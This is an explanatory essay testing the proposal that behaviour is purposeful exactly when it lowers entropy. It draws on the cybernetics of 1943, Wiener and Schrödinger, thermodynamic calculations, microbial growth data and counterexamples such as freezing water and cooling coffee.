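# Entropy reduction as a criterion for purposeful behaviour

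## The proposal and the physics behind it

The entropy criterion is a proposal that behaviour is purposeful if and only if it lowers entropy within a system and its outputs. Entropy is, loosely, a measure of disorder. More exactly, it measures how many detailed arrangements of a thing's parts fit its large-scale description. People ascribe purposes to cats, torpedoes, bacteria and chess programs, and they disagree about many of these cases. If purpose could be defined by entropy, physics could settle some of those disagreements. The concept of entropy dates from the nineteenth century. The attempt to tie it to purpose grew out of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which emerged in the 1940s.

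### The 1943 classification

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), one of the founding papers of cybernetics, the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow set out to classify behaviour without looking inside the thing that behaves. They defined an object's output as any change it produces in its surroundings, its input as any outside event that modifies it, and behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. They admitted that this definition of behaviour covers nearly everything, so they began dividing behaviour into classes.

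The first division separates active from passive behaviour by the source of the energy. In active behaviour the object supplies the energy in its output. It may have stored energy that came from outside, but the input does not drive the output directly. In passive behaviour the energy comes straight from the input, as when somebody throws a stone, or stays outside the object throughout, as when a soaring bird rides the wind.

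Active behaviour then divides into purposeful and purposeless. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or in space, with some other object or event. Rosenblueth and colleagues recognised that "may be interpreted" was imprecise and called their definition "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but they kept the concept because they found it useful. Their main support for it was voluntary action. A person who decides to drink from a glass of water selects a purpose, and the sequence of muscle contractions follows automatically.

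The more useful examples in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) are its machines. Engineers design a roulette wheel to behave without purpose. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its behaviour is not purposeful because its movement is not directed toward any particular final condition. Orderly behaviour therefore need not be purposeful. A gun can be used for a purpose, but it can also be fired at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism has its purpose built in.

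The last relevant division is between purposeful behaviour with feedback and without it. In the paper, feedback means control in which the measured distance from a goal is used to correct the next action. A machine that steers toward a moving light by the light's direction and intensity uses feedback. A snake striking at a frog does not, because the strike is over before a nerve signal could travel from the retina to the muscles and change its course. This division is in some tension with the paper's suggestion that all purposeful behaviour may require negative feedback. The two are consistent only if the snake's look at the frog before the strike counts as the signal from the goal, and "non-feedback" means that no correction arrives once the movement has begun.

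Feedback does not guarantee success. A badly damped machine steering toward a light overshoots it, corrects too hard, overshoots further the other way and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients with cerebellar damage, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths, until the water spills. They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by feedback.

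### Entropy in place of the goal

Worley (2021) keeps this scheme but replaces one part of it in *The Teleological Mechanism*, a short post of 19 January on the forum LessWrong. Behaviour counts as purposeful if it "creates a reduction in entropy within the system and its outputs", and as purposeless otherwise. The post contains no calculation. Worley notes that the new line does not quite match the one drawn in 1943, and is open to arguments that entropy is not the useful place to draw it.

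Entropy reduction is the second of three tests. A system has to be active, its behaviour has to be purposeful, which is what the entropy test checks, and feedback has to govern that behaviour. Only a system that passes all three "cares" about something, in Worley's vocabulary, meaning that it uses its own power to bring the world into some particular state. *The Teleological Mechanism* lists humans, plants, bacteria, many machines, evolution and AI among the things that pass, and rocks, planets and water among those that fail at least one test. If a lifeless thing turns out to lower entropy, the activity test or the feedback test may still exclude it. But the entropy test would then have failed to separate purposeful from purposeless behaviour among active systems, which is what Worley proposed it for.

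*The Purpose of Purpose*, a LessWrong post from May 2021, defines purpose as feedback optimising for a target, without using the word "entropy". For a tool with no feedback of its own, such as a spoon, the post locates the feedback in the person who shaped it.

The link between entropy and goal-seeking machines is much older than either post. Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954) describes a universe that runs down as a whole while organisation increases temporarily in local enclaves, some of which contain life. Wiener counted both machines and human beings among these enclaves, calling them "pockets of decreasing entropy". Erwin Schrödinger had made a similar point in 1944, when he remarked that organisms feed on negative entropy.

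Wiener thought machines lower entropy through feedback. In one of his examples, a lift's outer door should open because the lift has arrived at the floor, not just because somebody ordered it there, since something may have delayed it and the passenger would step into an empty shaft. Checks of this kind counter a machine's tendency toward disorganisation, and so bring about "a temporary and local reversal of the normal direction of entropy". Worley instead treats feedback and lower entropy as separate tests, so a thing could pass one and fail the other.

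Wiener also saw a problem with turning this picture into a definition. He wrote that we can use the word "life" for everything that lowers entropy locally, but the word will then cover "many astronomical phenomena which have only the shadiest resemblance to life". He gave no examples, but a cloud of gas contracting into a star is one. It radiates heat as it shrinks, so the entropy of the gas falls, while the radiation carries away more entropy than the gas loses. Wiener's warning was about "life", but a page earlier he had listed "purpose" with it among the words too loose for exact science, and the gas cloud is no better a candidate for purpose than for life. He advised avoiding such words and saying only that machines may resemble human beings in lowering entropy locally. This claim is much weaker than the entropy criterion, because it only identifies something that organisms and machines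 have in common, and he expected other things to have it too.

### Entropy, from heat to bits

Physicists first defined entropy through heat. When a body at absolute temperature T takes in a small quantity of heat Q, slowly enough that the process could run backwards, its entropy rises by

ΔS = Q / T,

in joules per kelvin. When it gives up heat, its entropy falls by the same rule. Because temperature is the divisor, a given quantity of heat counts for more in a cold body than in a hot one.

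Suppose a large block of metal at 400 kelvin (127 °C) gives 1,000 joules of heat to a room at 300 kelvin, and the change in either temperature is small enough to ignore. The block loses 1,000/400 = 2.5 joules per kelvin of entropy, and the room gains 1,000/300, or about 3.33. Total entropy rises by about 0.83 joules per kelvin, even though the block's own entropy falls. The fall in the block is a local entropy reduction, which is a decrease in one part of the world accompanied by an equal or larger increase elsewhere.

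Ludwig Boltzmann's work explained what the quantity measures. A macrostate is a coarse description of a system, such as its temperature and volume, and a vast number of microscopic arrangements satisfy any one such description. If that number is W, and all the arrangements are equally likely, the entropy is

S = k ln W,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The block has fewer arrangements open to it after it has cooled, because there is less energy to share out among its atoms. The logarithm is there so that entropies add. Two separate blocks with W₁ and W₂ arrangements have W₁ × W₂ between them, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Josiah Willard Gibbs extended the formula to arrangements with unequal probabilities p, for which S = −k Σ p ln p. Wiener drew a moral from Gibbs's version that matters for any use of entropy as a criterion. Entropy, he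 wrote, belongs to sets of possible worlds, and so to the answers to particular questions about the world. A different coarse description of the same block gives a different entropy.

In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon published a formula of the same shape for messages. The Shannon entropy of a probability distribution is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. Heat does not enter into it. The probabilities can belong to letters in a text or to the places where a torpedo ends up.

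When the probabilities in Shannon's formula are those of a body's microscopic arrangements, thermodynamic entropy S and Shannon entropy H differ only by a constant factor: S = (k ln 2) × H. One bit then corresponds to 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin, and 1 joule per kelvin to about 1.04 × 10²³ bits. The metal block lost about 2.6 × 10²³ bits when it cooled slightly, which is roughly the capacity of 33 billion one-terabyte drives. Setting every bit to zero on one such drive full of random data lowers its entropy by less than a ten-billionth of a joule per kelvin. At room temperature, losing 23 billionths of a joule of heat would lower it by the same amount. Creating any order that a person would notice, such as a sorted file or a tidy desk, changes entropy far less than the heat involved in creating it does.

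Wiener and Shannon related information to entropy with opposite signs, which can cause confusion here. Wiener treated the information in a message as essentially the negative of its entropy, a measure of organisation. In Shannon's formula, an unpredictable source has more entropy and its messages carry more information. Both men agreed that an improbable message gives the receiver more information, and Wiener's example was that clichés are less illuminating than great poems. Anyone who treats low Shannon entropy in outputs as a sign of purpose will therefore rank clichés above great poems.

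The second law of thermodynamics is the reason why a fall in entropy seems to call for an explanation at all. In an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with anything else, entropy does not fall, except for small chance fluctuations. Organisms and machines are not isolated. For such open systems, Prigogine (1977), in *Time, Structure and Fluctuations*, his Nobel lecture, split the change in entropy into two parts:

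dS = dᵢS + dₑS.

Processes inside the system create the first part, dᵢS, which is never negative. Heat and matter carry the second part, dₑS, into or out of the system, so it can have either sign. A system's entropy can therefore fall only if its entropy export, the entropy it passes to its surroundings in heat or waste matter, exceeds the total of what it takes in and what it creates. The entropy production of a whole process is the net entropy it creates in the system and its surroundings together, which is never negative on average.

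A computer that draws 60 watts, with its case at a steady 300 kelvin, produces about 0.2 joules per kelvin of entropy every second and releases the same amount to its surroundings. Its own entropy therefore stays constant, however useful its work is, and clearly falls only after someone switches the computer off and it cools.

People already disagreed in the 1950s about how far these sums apply to living things. Wiener acknowledged in a footnote that some people doubted whether entropy and biological disorganisation were the same quantity, but he put off answering them. He thought it was too much to expect a definition of entropy that every writer would accept, except for a closed, isolated system. Physicists can often calculate the entropy of an open system by dividing it into small parts, each close to equilibrium, and adding up their entropies. This method works well for a warm computer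 but less well for the inside of a cell.

The second law also creates a problem for the words "and its outputs". Under the 1943 definition, an object's output is any change it produces in its surroundings, so the metal block's outputs include the warming of the room. If that warming is counted, entropy within the block and its outputs has risen by 0.83 joules per kelvin. The same problem applies to every system, because a system taken together with everything it exchanges energy or matter with is in effect isolated, and a lasting net fall in entropy is impossible there. Read literally, then, the criterion implies that no behaviour is purposeful. "Outputs" has to mean something narrower, such as the things a system makes or arranges, excluding waste heat. Somebody therefore has to draw a boundary between the system and its surroundings. The criterion includes no rule for drawing it, and Worley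 accepted, in a reply to a reader of the post, that the boundary is a free choice.

### Two claims and two readings

"If and only if" joins two claims that can fail separately. The first is that lowering entropy is enough for purpose. One thing that lowers entropy but plainly has no purpose would refute it, and the cooling block and the contracting gas cloud are both candidates. The second is that purpose requires lowering entropy, which one purposeful act that raised entropy or left it unchanged would refute. The computer at its steady temperature already seems to be a problem for this second claim, unless its outputs can provide the required reduction.

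The two claims also need different repairs, and the repairs conflict. To save the claim that lower entropy is enough, a defender can add the other two tests, for energy and feedback. The energy test does little to exclude the block, because a block that took up heat yesterday and gives it off today has stored energy from a remote input, which the 1943 definition of active behaviour allows. The feedback test does exclude the block, but then feedback, rather than lower entropy, is what distinguishes purposeful behaviour. To save the claim that lower entropy is required, a defender can redraw the boundary or choose another coarse description until some entropy falls. But with that much freedom, some entropy falls in almost any process, purposeful or not, which makes it even harder to claim that lower entropy is enough.

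Much also depends on which kind of entropy is meant. Worley meant the physical quantity, and told the same reader that purpose, as the post proposes it, "is about thermodynamics". But the proposal could also be read as referring to Shannon entropy, which would measure the spread of outcomes over repeated trials.

A process can narrow the spread of outcomes while producing far more thermodynamic entropy. Wiener's example is a gun that must swing to a given bearing in all weathers. It moves easily when its grease is warm but lags when the grease is frozen or full of sand, so a feedback element measures the lag and adds a push. Suppose the gun is equally likely to stop in any of sixteen one-degree sectors without feedback, and in either of two with it. Feedback then lowers the entropy of the gun's final position from 4 bits to 1. Suppose also that the extra pushing turns 300 joules of electrical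 energy into heat at 300 kelvin. This adds 1 joule per kelvin, or about 10²³ bits, to the thermodynamic entropy of the gun and its surroundings taken together. Whether any part of them has lost thermodynamic entropy depends on where the boundary is drawn.

The spread reading handles the machines of 1943 well. A torpedo launched from many different places arrives at roughly the same target, so the spread falls. A roulette wheel with 37 pockets scatters the croupier's nearly identical throws evenly, so the spread rises, to as much as 5.2 bits. The reading also gets the clock right, though this is less obvious. A hundred clocks set to random times will disagree exactly as much an hour later, because they run in an orderly way but do not converge on a common end. On the physical reading, the three machines look much alike, since each uses up energy and gives off heat.

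The physicist Inés Samengo uses this convergence from many starting states to one end to argue that goal-directed behaviour corresponds one to one with open subsystems whose entropy decreases. This criterion can't classify a single act on its own, because one act has no spread, so the result depends on which other trials somebody chooses to group with it. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl also ends up at the bottom, which reduces the spread of its positions as reliably as any torpedo does. The marble can be classed as passive under the 1943 scheme because its energy came from the hand that lifted it, but that classification is based on energy rather than entropy.

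## A growing microbe: do living things lower their entropy?

Chemists have been putting microbes in calorimeters, which measure heat, for decades, and some of their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that living things lower entropy. Bacteria ought to be an easy case for the entropy criterion, because Worley listed them among the things that pass all three tests and their growth appears to create order. A bacterium growing in broth takes in sugar and salts and makes membranes, enzymes and a second copy of its genome.

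### Schrödinger's negative entropy

That idea is famous mostly because of one chapter of Schrödinger's short book *What is Life?* (1944). He wrote that we call a piece of matter alive when it goes on "doing something", such as moving or exchanging material, for much longer than lifeless matter would in similar conditions. When lifeless matter is left alone, its temperature soon evens out, its chemical reactions finish, and it reaches equilibrium, the state of maximum entropy. An organism also produces entropy all the time, so it drifts toward the same state, which for an organism is death.

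Schrödinger argued that food prevents this by supplying negative entropy. He ruled out matter as such, since one nitrogen atom is as good as another. He also ruled out energy, since an adult's energy content stays constant and any calorie is as good as any other. Animals eat highly ordered organic compounds and return them in a degraded form, and the difference offsets the entropy that living produces. Plants get most of their negative entropy from sunlight.

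Schrödinger's organism keeps itself at a "stationary and fairly low entropy level" rather than lowering its entropy. In this respect, a healthy adult is like a computer running at a steady temperature. The entropy criterion requires a reduction, so a growing organism is a fairer test of it than an adult. The chapter also implies that an organism's waste has more entropy than its food, which chemists can check one species at a time.

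Physicists objected, and Schrödinger added a note to the chapter. Had he been writing for them alone, he explained, he would have discussed free energy instead. The Gibbs free energy of a substance is G = H − TS, where H is its enthalpy, roughly its heat content at constant pressure. For a reaction at constant temperature and pressure,

−ΔG/T = ΔS − ΔH/T.

Here ΔS is the change in the entropy of the chemicals themselves. The heat they give off is −ΔH, so −ΔH/T is the entropy that this heat adds to the surroundings. The sum of ΔS and −ΔH/T is the total entropy production, so a fall in free energy is equivalent to a rise in total entropy. A reaction can go ahead even if its chemicals lose entropy, provided it gives off enough heat.

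The physicist Francis Simon pointed out to Schrödinger that negative entropy could not explain why people have to eat complicated organic compounds rather than charcoal or diamond pulp. Schrödinger agreed. He wrote that coal and the oxygen needed to burn it are also highly ordered, but most of the entropy from burning coal leaves as heat. Standard tables support this. Burning 12 grams of carbon changes the entropy of the chemicals by only about 3 joules per kelvin, while the 394 kilojoules of heat released raise the entropy of surroundings at 25 °C by about 1,320 joules per kelvin. Schrödinger took back his joke about menus and called the heat that animals give off essential, because it is how they get rid of surplus entropy.

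This note changes the claim more than its modest tone suggests. In the chapter, low entropy comes in with the food, whereas in the note, entropy leaves with the heat. If enough entropy leaves this way, the food need not have less entropy than the waste.

### Pauling, Perutz and Popper

Linus Pauling and Max Perutz, both Nobel laureates in chemistry, were still objecting to Schrödinger's discussion of negative entropy in 1987, in a volume for his centenary. Pauling thought the discussion had perhaps made a negative contribution to the understanding of life, and complained that Schrödinger never defined the system whose entropy he was discussing. He gave the example of a cold-blooded animal sealed in a capsule that lets heat through but not matter. The animal lives for a while, and its free energy must fall, but Pauling wrote that nobody can tell whether its entropy rises or falls without more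 information. Gnaiger, in *Negative entropy for living systems*, later arranged passages from Schrödinger, Pauling and Perutz into an imaginary conversation.

Pauling thought the real question was how a cell puts amino acids in the right order to make a particular protein. A protein with a definite sequence does have lower entropy than a similar one with a random sequence, but that order comes from the cell's genes, not from its food. The reduction is also small. Specifying a chain of 300 amino acids of 20 kinds takes at most about 1,300 bits, equivalent to 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per kelvin. A bacterium contains a few million protein molecules, so the total is around 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per kelvin. *Thermodynamic properties of microorganisms* (Popovic, 2019) estimates the entropy of a whole *E. coli* cell at 3.0 × 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin, so the order in its protein sequences equals about 1 per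 cent of that.

Perutz relied on Simon, who had told Schrödinger that the entropy changes of the chemicals in a living body are insignificant compared with the heat it has to shed. Perutz added that most of the free energy in ATP, the molecule that carries chemical energy around the cell, is enthalpy. Gnaiger replied that this is true under standard biochemical conditions, but entropy's share rises to 40 per cent at the concentrations found in living cells.

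Gnaiger thought the two sides were mostly describing the same truth in different terms. If an organism is in a steady state and does no work on its surroundings, the free energy it takes in with food equals the temperature multiplied by the entropy it exports. Feeding on free energy and exporting entropy are then the same process. In this sense Schrödinger was right, but only if "negative entropy" covers heat as well as matter.

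Karl Popper raised a different objection in *Unended Quest* (1974). He accepted that organisms do what Schrödinger described, but denied that this sets them apart. He wrote that the same is true of every steam engine, and that every oil-fired boiler and self-winding watch is also "continually sucking orderliness from its environment". This was a little unfair to Schrödinger, who first distinguished life by the fact that it keeps going, and used negative entropy to explain how. But the objection works against anyone who uses negative entropy to define life. It also applies to purpose, since the 1943 classification counted a clock's behaviour as orderly but not purposeful. Convection cells and other dissipative structures, ordered patterns that last only while energy flows through them, export entropy as well.

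### The entropy balance of growth

Popper's boiler shows that exporting entropy is not enough for life. Whether living things at least share some characteristic effect on the entropy of what they consume and release is a matter for measurement. Cossetto, Rodenfels and Sartori (2025), in *Charting dissipation across the microbial world*, wrote the balance for a population of cells growing at a steady rate as

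P = γs − q/T + c ≥ 0,

with different letters for some of the terms. Every term is a rate per unit volume of cells:

- P is the entropy production.
- γs is the entropy of the new cells, the growth rate γ multiplied by the entropy s of a unit volume of biomass.
- −q/T is the entropy that leaves as heat. The sign convention makes q negative when cells give off heat, so this term is then positive.
- c is the entropy of the chemicals the cells release minus the entropy of those they take in.

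Schrödinger's chapter, read as a claim about food and waste, is correct only if c is positive. The second law doesn't guarantee that, because it requires only that the whole sum not be negative.

The data come from a collection of 504 growth records that the same team described in Cossetto, Rodenfels and Sartori (2025), *Thermodynamic dissipation constrains metabolic versatility of unicellular growth*. The collection draws on eight decades of published experiments and covers more than 70 species and over a hundred types of metabolism. Most experimenters had measured only some of the chemicals going in and out, so the team inferred the rest by balancing the atoms of each element. For 98 records they could compare their calculated heat with a measured value, and the two generally agreed. They discarded the data points that appeared to break the second law, which were fewer than 1 per cent of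 the total. This means the collection can be used to show the different ways microbes comply with the law, but not to test the law itself.

Cossetto and colleagues found all three combinations that the law permits. Some microbes give off heat while the entropy of their chemicals either falls or rises, which makes two groups. A third group absorbs heat, and the rising entropy of its chemicals more than makes up for this. Microbes that breathe oxygen are on the border between the first two groups, because nearly all the entropy they export leaves as heat and c is close to zero.

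The table gives an example of each, in joules per kelvin at 25 °C. It covers only the reaction that supplies the energy and leaves out the food that becomes new cells. The acetate row is based on values from *Endothermic microbial growth* (von Stockar, Marison and Liu, 2000), and the other rows on standard tables.

| Reaction | Entropy change of the chemicals | Entropy that heat adds to the surroundings | Total |
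|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide and hydrogen to methane and water, per mole of carbon dioxide | −410 | +850 | +440 |
| Glucose and oxygen to carbon dioxide and water, per mole of glucose | +260 | +9,400 | +9,660 |
| Glucose to ethanol and carbon dioxide, per mole of glucose | +540 | +230 | +770 |
| Acetate to methane and carbon dioxide, per mole of acetate | +177 | −57 | +120 |

### Two ways of making methane

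The first and last rows belong to methanogens, single-celled organisms that live without oxygen and release methane. Those in the first row live on carbon dioxide and hydrogen:

CO₂ + 4H₂ → CH₄ + 2H₂O.

When the microbe turns one mole of carbon dioxide gas and four of hydrogen gas into one mole of methane and two of liquid water, the entropy of these substances falls from about 737 to about 326 joules per kelvin. Most of the fall comes from turning five molecules of gas into one, since gas molecules can be arranged in far more ways than molecules in a liquid. The reaction goes ahead because it also releases 253 kilojoules of heat. In a cell the gases are dissolved, which changes the figures, but Cossetto and colleagues found that entropy also falls under standard biological conditions. New cells hardly affect the result, because the microbe makes only about a hundredth of a mole of cell carbon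 for each mole of hydrogen it uses.

This microbe's waste has less than half the entropy of its food, so it does not feed on negative entropy as Schrödinger's chapter describes, although it fits his later note well. Von Stockar and colleagues called this kind of growth "entropy retarded" because the entropy change of the chemicals opposes it.

This methanogen does, however, seem to fit the entropy criterion well. If "outputs" means the chemicals that a system makes, excluding heat, it turns high-entropy inputs into low-entropy outputs. Hot nickel does this too, though it has no more purpose than any other piece of metal. Chemists use it to catalyse the same reaction, and the entropy of the chemicals still falls even though the water comes off as steam.

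Other methanogens break acetate, the ion found in vinegar, into methane and carbon dioxide. Two gases replace one dissolved substance, so the entropy of the chemicals rises enough for the reaction to run while absorbing heat. Many researchers had thought that growth that absorbs heat was unlikely. Some early measures of how efficiently microbes grow were based on the assumption that growth always releases heat, as Saadat, Nies and colleagues (2020) recount in *Thermodynamic Limits and Optimality of Microbial Growth*.

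Von Stockar and colleagues tested this by growing *Methanosarcina barkeri* on acetic acid in a two-litre calorimeter at 37 °C. As the culture grew, the heat reading fell further and further below zero, in step with the release of methane and carbon dioxide. The culture absorbed 145 kilojoules of heat for each carbon-mole of new cells (the amount of dry cells containing one mole of carbon atoms). The experiment was the first to show directly that an organism living on chemical energy can cool its surroundings as it grows.

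The result depends partly on where the boundary is drawn. The calorimeter measured the whole vessel, including the heat that methane and carbon dioxide absorb as they leave the water. Von Stockar and colleagues recalculated the energy-yielding reaction with the boundary at the cell's surface. If both products stay dissolved, the reaction gives off 9 kilojoules of heat per mole of acetate instead of absorbing 17. But it then releases only 14.7 kilojoules of free energy, enough for at most about half the growth they observed. If the methane escapes as gas and the carbon dioxide stays dissolved as bicarbonate, which they considered more realistic, the reaction absorbs 5 kilojoules of heat and releases enough free energy for growth. They concluded that the cells can grow only because the methane escapes, so its evaporation is part of the process. This is a better reason for choosing a boundary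 than most, but it relies on knowing what the cells need to grow, which couldn't be worked out from the entropy figures alone.

*M. barkeri* may not be the only microbe that absorbs heat. Cossetto and colleagues calculated that several microbes that use sulphur or sulphate in place of oxygen do too, in some cases strongly.

### Does a cell have less entropy than its food?

Cossetto and colleagues give biomass a negative entropy, but the minus sign is a result of convention. It doesn't help a defender of the criterion who sets waste aside and counts only the new cells. They measure entropy relative to the chemical elements, so s is the entropy of the biomass minus that of the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen it contains, each in its pure form. Popovic estimated the absolute entropy of a carbon-mole of dry *E. coli*, about 25 grams, at 36 joules per kelvin, against 194 for its elements,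 a difference of −158. Three of those four elements are gases, and almost any solid or liquid formed from gases has a negative value, including liquid water at about −163 per mole.

A microbe's entropy is more usefully compared with that of its actual food, since no microbe eats pure carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. That requires absolute entropies, which researchers find by cooling a sample to near absolute zero and adding up Q/T as they warm it. According to BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, Edwin Battley's group was the first to do this with a microbe, using freeze-dried yeast.

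Popovic, Stenning and colleagues (2021), in *Elemental composition, heat capacity from 2 to 300 K*, measured five more species. *E. coli* had an entropy of 31.2 joules per kelvin per carbon-mole, *Pseudomonas fluorescens* 33.2, the mould *Penicillium chrysogenum* 34.4, *Streptococcus thermophilus* 37.0 and *Gluconobacter oxydans* 47.1. Crystalline glucose has about 35. Dried cells and dry sugar are not quite what a living culture contains, so small differences mean little, but the measurements show no sign that a bacterium has much less entropy than the sugar it grew on.

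Assembling a cell from its parts makes little difference either. The five values lie between those of DNA and proteins, so Popovic and colleagues concluded that assembling large molecules into cells does not lower their thermal entropy. Hansen, Criddle and Battley (2009), in *Biological calorimetry and the thermodynamics of the origination and evolution of life*, found almost no difference in entropy between live matter and a random mixture of molecules with the same composition. Sabater (2022), in *Entropy Perspectives of Molecular and Evolutionary Biology*, estimated that keeping substances in separate compartments reduces entropy by about 1 joule per kelvin per litre of tissue. A human body produces about 20 times as much entropy per litre every hour. Sabater also attributed a reduction of 40 to 50 joules per kelvin per litre to metabolism being far from equilibrium. But Sabater calculated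 that figure by dividing the free energy of burning the tissue's glucose by the temperature, and at a steady temperature most of that energy would leave as heat.

These measurements rest on the assumption that a sample has no entropy left at absolute zero. A calorimeter would therefore give nearly the same reading for a cell's proteins and for the same amino acids strung together at random, so the measurements miss the order that interested Pauling. This omission helps a defender only slightly, since that order amounts to about 1 per cent of a cell's entropy.

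Whether a microbe has less entropy than its food depends on the food. Popovic estimated the entropy of a methanogen that lives on carbon dioxide and hydrogen at 33 joules per kelvin per carbon-mole. Growing one carbon-mole of it turns gases with a combined entropy of about 520 joules per kelvin into microbe and water with a combined entropy of about 140. So this microbe does have far less entropy than its food, mainly because its food is gas.

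Growth also raises an organism's total entropy by adding matter. Popovic calculated that the entropy of a *Pseudomonas* colony starting with 12,000 cells rose from 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ to 9.4 × 10⁻³ joules per kelvin in twelve hours, a 300,000-fold increase. Taken literally, "a reduction in entropy within the system" is the opposite of what happens in a growing colony. The criterion would have to be applied to the same atoms, first as food and then as cells, and the result would depend on whether the food is sugar or gas.

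Whatever a microbe eats, the entropy of its new cells is small compared with the entropy that growth produces. Cossetto and colleagues found that microbes typically dissipate about 500 kilojoules of free energy per carbon-mole of new cells. At 25 °C, this produces about 1,700 joules per kelvin of entropy, more than ten times the entropy difference between *E. coli* and the elements it is made of.

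### Local entropy reduction as a definition of life

Some biologists still include entropy reduction in their definitions of life. *Life is the self-regulating conversion of thermodynamic disequilibria into directed motion* (Pierce, 2022) defines life as a self-regulating process in which molecules repeatedly change shape in one direction, turning random thermal motion into directed motion and "performing work that locally reduces entropy". One such molecule is myosin, a protein that moves along filaments in muscle. Pierce calls these molecules heat engines, although they depend on chemical energy from ATP and a cell has no large temperature differences to drive them.

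Pierce's treatment of the usual counterexamples shows that entropy contributes little to the definition. Crystals lose entropy as they form, but Pierce excludes them, along with cyclones, because no molecular engines do the work. A loom turns wool into ordered cloth, but Pierce excludes it because it does not regulate, build or maintain itself. Fire is the only familiar case that Pierce excludes for raising entropy, and it is a poor choice, because burning glucose and respiring it have the same overall reaction and the same entropy change. A bacterium differs from a flame in having machinery that captures some of the energy and uses it to build more bacterium.

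The entropy criterion has the same problem with the two methanogens. If we count the chemicals they release, the one that eats hydrogen passes and the one that eats acetate fails, though both are reproducing. If we count heat as well, both fail, as everything must. If we count only new cells, a bacterium living on sugar is at best a borderline case. Anyone looking for life by its effect on entropy, as James Lovelock proposed to do on Mars, must also choose among these quantities.

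A defender of the criterion could adopt Schrödinger's wording and require only that a system keep its entropy low by exporting the entropy it produces. Every living cell, including both methanogens, has to do this to stay in a steady state, but Popper's boiler does it too.

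## Freezing water and convection cells: order without purpose

Popper's boiler is not quite a clean counterexample, because people built it for a purpose, and a defender of the criterion can say that the purpose is the builders'. Water in a pond loses a good deal of entropy when it freezes on a winter night, and nobody built the pond for that purpose.

### Ice and coffee

One mole of water weighs 18 grams and slightly overfills a tablespoon. When it freezes at 0 °C, or 273 kelvin, it gives off about 6,010 joules of heat. Ice and water can coexist at that temperature, so the process could run in either direction and the heat formula applies directly:

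ΔS = −6,010 / 273 ≈ −22 joules per kelvin.

When a mole of water freezes at 0 °C, it releases 6,010 joules of heat and its entropy falls by about 22.0 joules per kelvin. This is 3.8 bits per molecule, so freezing divides the number of arrangements open to the water by about 14 for each molecule. Molecules in the liquid tumble about and change neighbours, while those in ice only fluctuate around positions on a regular lattice (Jungblut and Dellago, 2016, *Pathways to self-organization*). If the night air is at −10 °C (263 kelvin), the heat released into it raises its entropy by about 22.8 joules per kelvin, so total entropy rises by about 0.8 joules per kelvin.

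A cup of coffee takes slightly more work, because its temperature changes as it cools. Adding up Q/T over many small steps gives a logarithm. For 250 grams of coffee cooling from 80 °C to 20 °C, with a specific heat of 4.18 joules per gram per kelvin,

ΔS = 250 × 4.18 × ln(293/353) ≈ −195 joules per kelvin.

The coffee loses 62,700 joules of heat to the room. At 20 °C, this raises the room's entropy by about 214 joules per kelvin, which is 19 more than the coffee's entropy falls, so total entropy rises. The coffee looks the same apart from the missing steam, but its entropy has fallen by as much as the reduction needed to order the protein sequences of about five thousand trillion bacteria.

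If we leave out waste heat, as the criterion requires, both the ice and the coffee have lowered the entropy within the system and its outputs. Wiener's warning about local entropy reduction covered such cases. Water passes the entropy test while it is freezing, so if it fails one of the three tests, as Worley holds, it must fail the activity test or the feedback test.

The activity test excludes neither the coffee nor the pond. The coffee gives off stored heat, as the cooling metal block did, and the pond's heat comes from its own molecules binding together more tightly. Worley contrasts active plants and animals with a rock that changes only when something outside heats it, but nothing outside is heating the pond. Requiring the system to generate its own energy would exclude the coffee, which was heated by a kettle, but it would also exclude the torpedo, because somebody had to charge its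 battery. Worley concedes that even a plant might count as passive because its energy comes from the sun. Requiring mechanical work instead of heat doesn't help much either, since water expands by about 9 per cent when it freezes and can burst pipes.

The remaining criterion is feedback. Ice on a pond slows its own growth, since a thicker layer insulates the water below, but nothing in the pond compares the thickness with a target and corrects the difference. The feedback test therefore classifies both the pond and the coffee correctly, while the entropy test misclassifies both.

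### When the ordered arrangement has more entropy

Visible order is not a reliable sign of low entropy, even in water, although ice is both orderly and low in entropy. In 1724 Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit found that boiled water in sealed containers stayed liquid outdoors on winter nights as cold as −9 °C. When he dropped in small ice crystals, it froze suddenly. Jungblut and Dellago explain that forming a crystal's surface takes free energy in proportion to its area, while freezing its interior releases free energy in proportion to its volume. Very small crystals therefore tend to melt again, and only those that get past a critical size through chance fluctuations keep growing.

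Suppose a mole of water at −9 °C sits in a perfectly insulated flask, and a speck of ice starts it freezing. The heat released by freezing can't escape, so it warms the contents to 0 °C, by which point about 11 per cent of the water has frozen. Freezing lowers the entropy of the contents by 2.48 joules per kelvin, and warming raises it by 2.52. The flask now contains a visible crystal but has slightly more entropy than before, as the second law requires of an isolated system.

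In the flask, the entropy gained through warming offsets the entropy lost as ice forms. But for hard spheres, idealised balls that cannot overlap and otherwise exert no force on one another, the ordered arrangement can itself have the higher entropy. *Three lectures on statistical mechanics* (2016) points out that every arrangement without overlaps has the same energy. In a box of fixed volume, therefore, only entropy can favour one arrangement over another.

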